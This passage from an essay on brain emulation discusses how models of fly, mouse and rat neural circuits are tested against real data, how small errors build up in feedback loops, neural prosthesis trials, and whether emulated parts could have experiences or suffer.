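The best results so far come from flies, where modellers have used the wiring diagram to predict neural activity that they hadn't used to fit the model. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They took the connections from electron microscopy, which left 734 unknown parameters, such as how fast each type of cell responds. They set these by training the network to detect motion in films, without using any recordings of neurons.

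They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best models with results from 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's cells respond more to increases in light and others to decreases. Together, the ten models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where it was already known, and the best single model did so for 30.

But the same wiring and training still allowed different solutions. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 models it preferred upward motion, in others downward motion, and in others it had no preference. Average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The models where T4c preferred downward motion therefore did less than half a percent worse than the correct ones, and a test of performance alone would hardly have separated them. Selecting the models with the right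 preference in T4c also selected the right behaviour in two of the cell types that feed it. A modeller can therefore learn much more by recording from a few well-chosen cells inside a part than by measuring the part's output more precisely.

This method requires knowing what the circuit is for. Ila Fiete, also quoted by the McGovern Institute, says the challenge will be to extend such work to a whole brain, where researchers don't know what most circuits do.

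Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a model of the fly's brain with only one free parameter to predict which neurons respond to sugar, which ones make the fly extend its mouthparts, and which ones it needs to do so. They then used light to activate or silence many of these neurons in live flies. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% agreed with the experiments.

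That figure includes a screen of 106 cell types, most of which produced no movement. The model classified 101 of them correctly, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92. Without the screen, accuracy was 84%. The model's response to sugar did depend on the real wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in 100 versions of the model, sugar activated the key motor neuron in only one.

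Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type that probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It was also wrong about a cell that seems to signal with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues say that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. A model can thus predict which neurons matter for a behaviour while getting much of the brain's activity wrong, and nobody knows which of those errors would matter to experience.

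### A mouse model that predicts without copying

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues fitted a model to recordings of neural activity instead of a wiring diagram. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice and trained the main part of a deep neural network on over 900 minutes of data from eight of the mice. They then froze that part and fitted the rest to data from new mice. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and real responses, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1.

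With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the network's predictions for the typical neuron scored above 0.65 on new films. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to reach that score. The network was trained only on natural films, but it also predicted responses to drifting stripes, with a score above 0.55 after 16 minutes of data.

The network's predictions are impressive, but its layers don't correspond to cells and synapses in the mouse, so it simulates the cortex without emulating it. A laboratory that accepted whichever model best predicted recordings might choose this network over a detailed emulation of the same tissue. Sandberg's rule would then be hard to apply, because the network has no living counterpart with the same internal organisation.

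### Virtual tissue with a known answer

Researchers can't fully check a reconstruction of real tissue because nobody knows all the correct answers. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes a way around this. The foundation, a nonprofit devoted to whole-brain emulation, is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge that works as follows:

1. A program grows virtual neurons with realistic branches, connects them and trains them to perform a hidden function.
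2. It produces the data a laboratory would get from this tissue, including electron microscope images and electrode recordings, with realistic noise.
3. Contestants receive only the data and try to build a working copy.
4. The organisers score each copy mainly on whether it performs the hidden function, and also on how closely its activity and structure match the original.

The challenge had not launched when the Carboncopies Foundation described it in December 2025. It should be good at exposing methods that fail even under ideal conditions. But very different circuits can perform the same function, so the secondary scores for activity and structure may be more useful than the main score. The virtual tissue also contains only what its programmers include. If they leave out neuropeptides, a method that ignores them could get full marks and then fail on a fly. The foundation accepts that success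 on virtual tissue doesn't guarantee success on real tissue.

The foundation also says that no one has yet validated a working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. This is compatible with the fly results, because a model can make many correct predictions about feeding and grooming before anyone has validated it as a model of the whole brain.

### Small errors in a loop

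Parts that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose that two parts, A and B, excite each other, and each passes on 95% of the signal it receives. A signal that goes once around the loop comes back at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of its original strength. It keeps circulating, so the total signal builds up to

$$1 + L + L^2 + L^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-L},$$

where $L$ is the fraction that returns after each trip. With $L$ at 0.9025, the total is about 10.3 times the original signal.

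Now suppose a laboratory accepts any simulated part whose strength is within about 5% of the living part's.

| Error in each part | Strength of each part | Fraction returned, $L$ | Total signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.903 | 10.3 |
| 2% too strong | 0.969 | 0.939 | 16.4 |
| 5% too strong | 0.998 | 0.995 | 200 |
| 6% too strong | 1.007 | 1.014 | Grows without limit |
| 5% too weak | 0.903 | 0.815 | 5.4 |

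If A fed B but B sent nothing back, two errors of 5% would make the final signal about 10% too strong. In the loop, the same errors make it nearly 20 times too strong, and slightly larger errors make it grow without limit.

The example is deliberately sensitive to small errors. If each part passed on only half its signal, errors of 5% would change the total by less than 4%. Inhibitory loops also tend to shrink errors, and real neurons can't fire infinitely fast. But a modeller has to know how close a loop is to runaway activity before deciding how accurate its parts must be, and testing the parts one at a time with replayed inputs can fail to reveal that.

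### Putting the part into a living brain

A living brain can supply an emulated part's missing inputs and respond to its outputs. By one standard Jonas and Kording describe, we understand a brain region if we can replace it with a synthetic component. In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues did something close to this with the lobster's pyloric circuit. They connected an electronic neuron to living neurons whose rhythm was impaired, with signals passing both ways, and the normal rhythm returned. This is a much better test than comparing the electronic neuron with a living one in isolation, although the work on 20 million circuits suggests that many other electronic neurons might also have passed.

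In 2011, Theodore Berger and colleagues reported trying something similar in the hippocampus of rats that had to remember which of two levers they had pressed. They built a statistical model that predicted the firing of CA1 neurons from the firing of neurons in CA3, which sends signals to CA1. When a drug disrupted the rats' hippocampal activity, stimulating CA1 with patterns from the model partly restored their performance.

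In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested the approach in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The patients saw pictures and later had to pick them out from others. Stimulation based on each patient's own CA3 and CA1 activity improved short-term memory by 37% and later recognition by 35%.

These trials show that a model's output can be useful to a brain, but they don't validate an emulated hippocampus. The human patients kept their own hippocampus, and the device stimulated it. The model also linked a few recorded inputs to a few outputs without copying the circuit between them. A stronger test would remove or silence a region, let an emulation take over all its connections, and check whether the animal could still learn, adapt and recover from disturbances. Existing electrodes reach far too few neurons to do this in a mammal.

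### Gradual replacement and experience

If such a replacement worked, it would be tempting to conclude that the emulated part has whatever experience the living part had. The best-known argument for something like this is the one David Chalmers published in 1995, which develops the thought experiment about swapping neurons for artificial ones:

1. Suppose that a brain made of chips, organised exactly like yours, would have no experience.
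2. Replace your neurons with chips one at a time. Each chip does exactly what the neuron did, so you go on saying and judging the same things.
3. At some point your experience either disappears suddenly or fades gradually.
4. It would be strange for a whole visual scene to vanish because of one neuron.
5. If it fades, at some stage you see only a dull pink while you sincerely insist that you see bright red, although you are attentive and thinking clearly.
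6. It's implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, so the chip brain probably has experiences like yours.

Critics can point out that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, people who have gone blind from brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers can reply that these people have damaged brains, while all the reasoning in the chip brain works normally. Integrated information theory conflicts with the argument more directly, because it implies that chips that do the same job as neurons may still lack the physical structure needed for experience.

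Actually replacing the neurons with chips wouldn't show whether the person's experience had changed. If the chips do exactly what the neurons did, the person will say that nothing has changed, whether or not that is true. A different answer would show only that the chips were functionally different. The argument therefore depends on how plausible it is that someone could be so mistaken about their own experience.

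We also learn little from it about a part on its own, because Chalmers starts with a conscious person and preserves the organisation of the whole brain. A cochlear implant replaces the damaged sensory cells of the inner ear, and many people with one can follow speech, but hardly anyone thinks that the implant itself hears, only that it sends signals to a brain that does. An emulated piece of visual cortex might likewise enable the person's sight without being part of what the experience consists of. Even if it were part of the person's experience, it might have no experience once disconnected.

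The Carboncopies Foundation worries that a medical emulation might behave like the patient without experiencing anything. It favours the theory that the right functional organisation guarantees subjective experience. If that theory is true, carefully validating the emulation's function would remove the worry. But this validation, like a matching complexity score, is not evidence for the theory.

### Joining parts before they are ready

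The harder it is to check a part alone, the sooner a modeller has to join it to others to find out whether it works. The first joined systems are then likely to malfunction, since they are built partly to find their faults, and the modeller may need to run many faulty versions before getting one right.

Some malfunctions would probably reduce the risk of suffering. Runaway excitation across the cortex resembles a generalised seizure, which usually causes loss of consciousness. A fault in an affect circuit could be much worse. The woman with Parkinson's disease who fell into despair when her doctors switched on an electrode had an otherwise working brain with one small region receiving the wrong input. A joined model with a wrongly tuned midbrain could be in a similar state for a whole run, and researchers who checked only its movements or average firing rates might not notice.

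Emulating a small whole animal avoids much of this, because its brain is complete and the emulation can be compared with the animal's behaviour, but it is also difficult. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for decades, yet they still haven't emulated its brain activity, Davy Deng, who works on digital brains at MIT, told the McGovern Institute. He wants to supplement the diagram with the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole worm as it behaves. Such recordings are far easier to get from a transparent animal a millimetre long than from a mouse.
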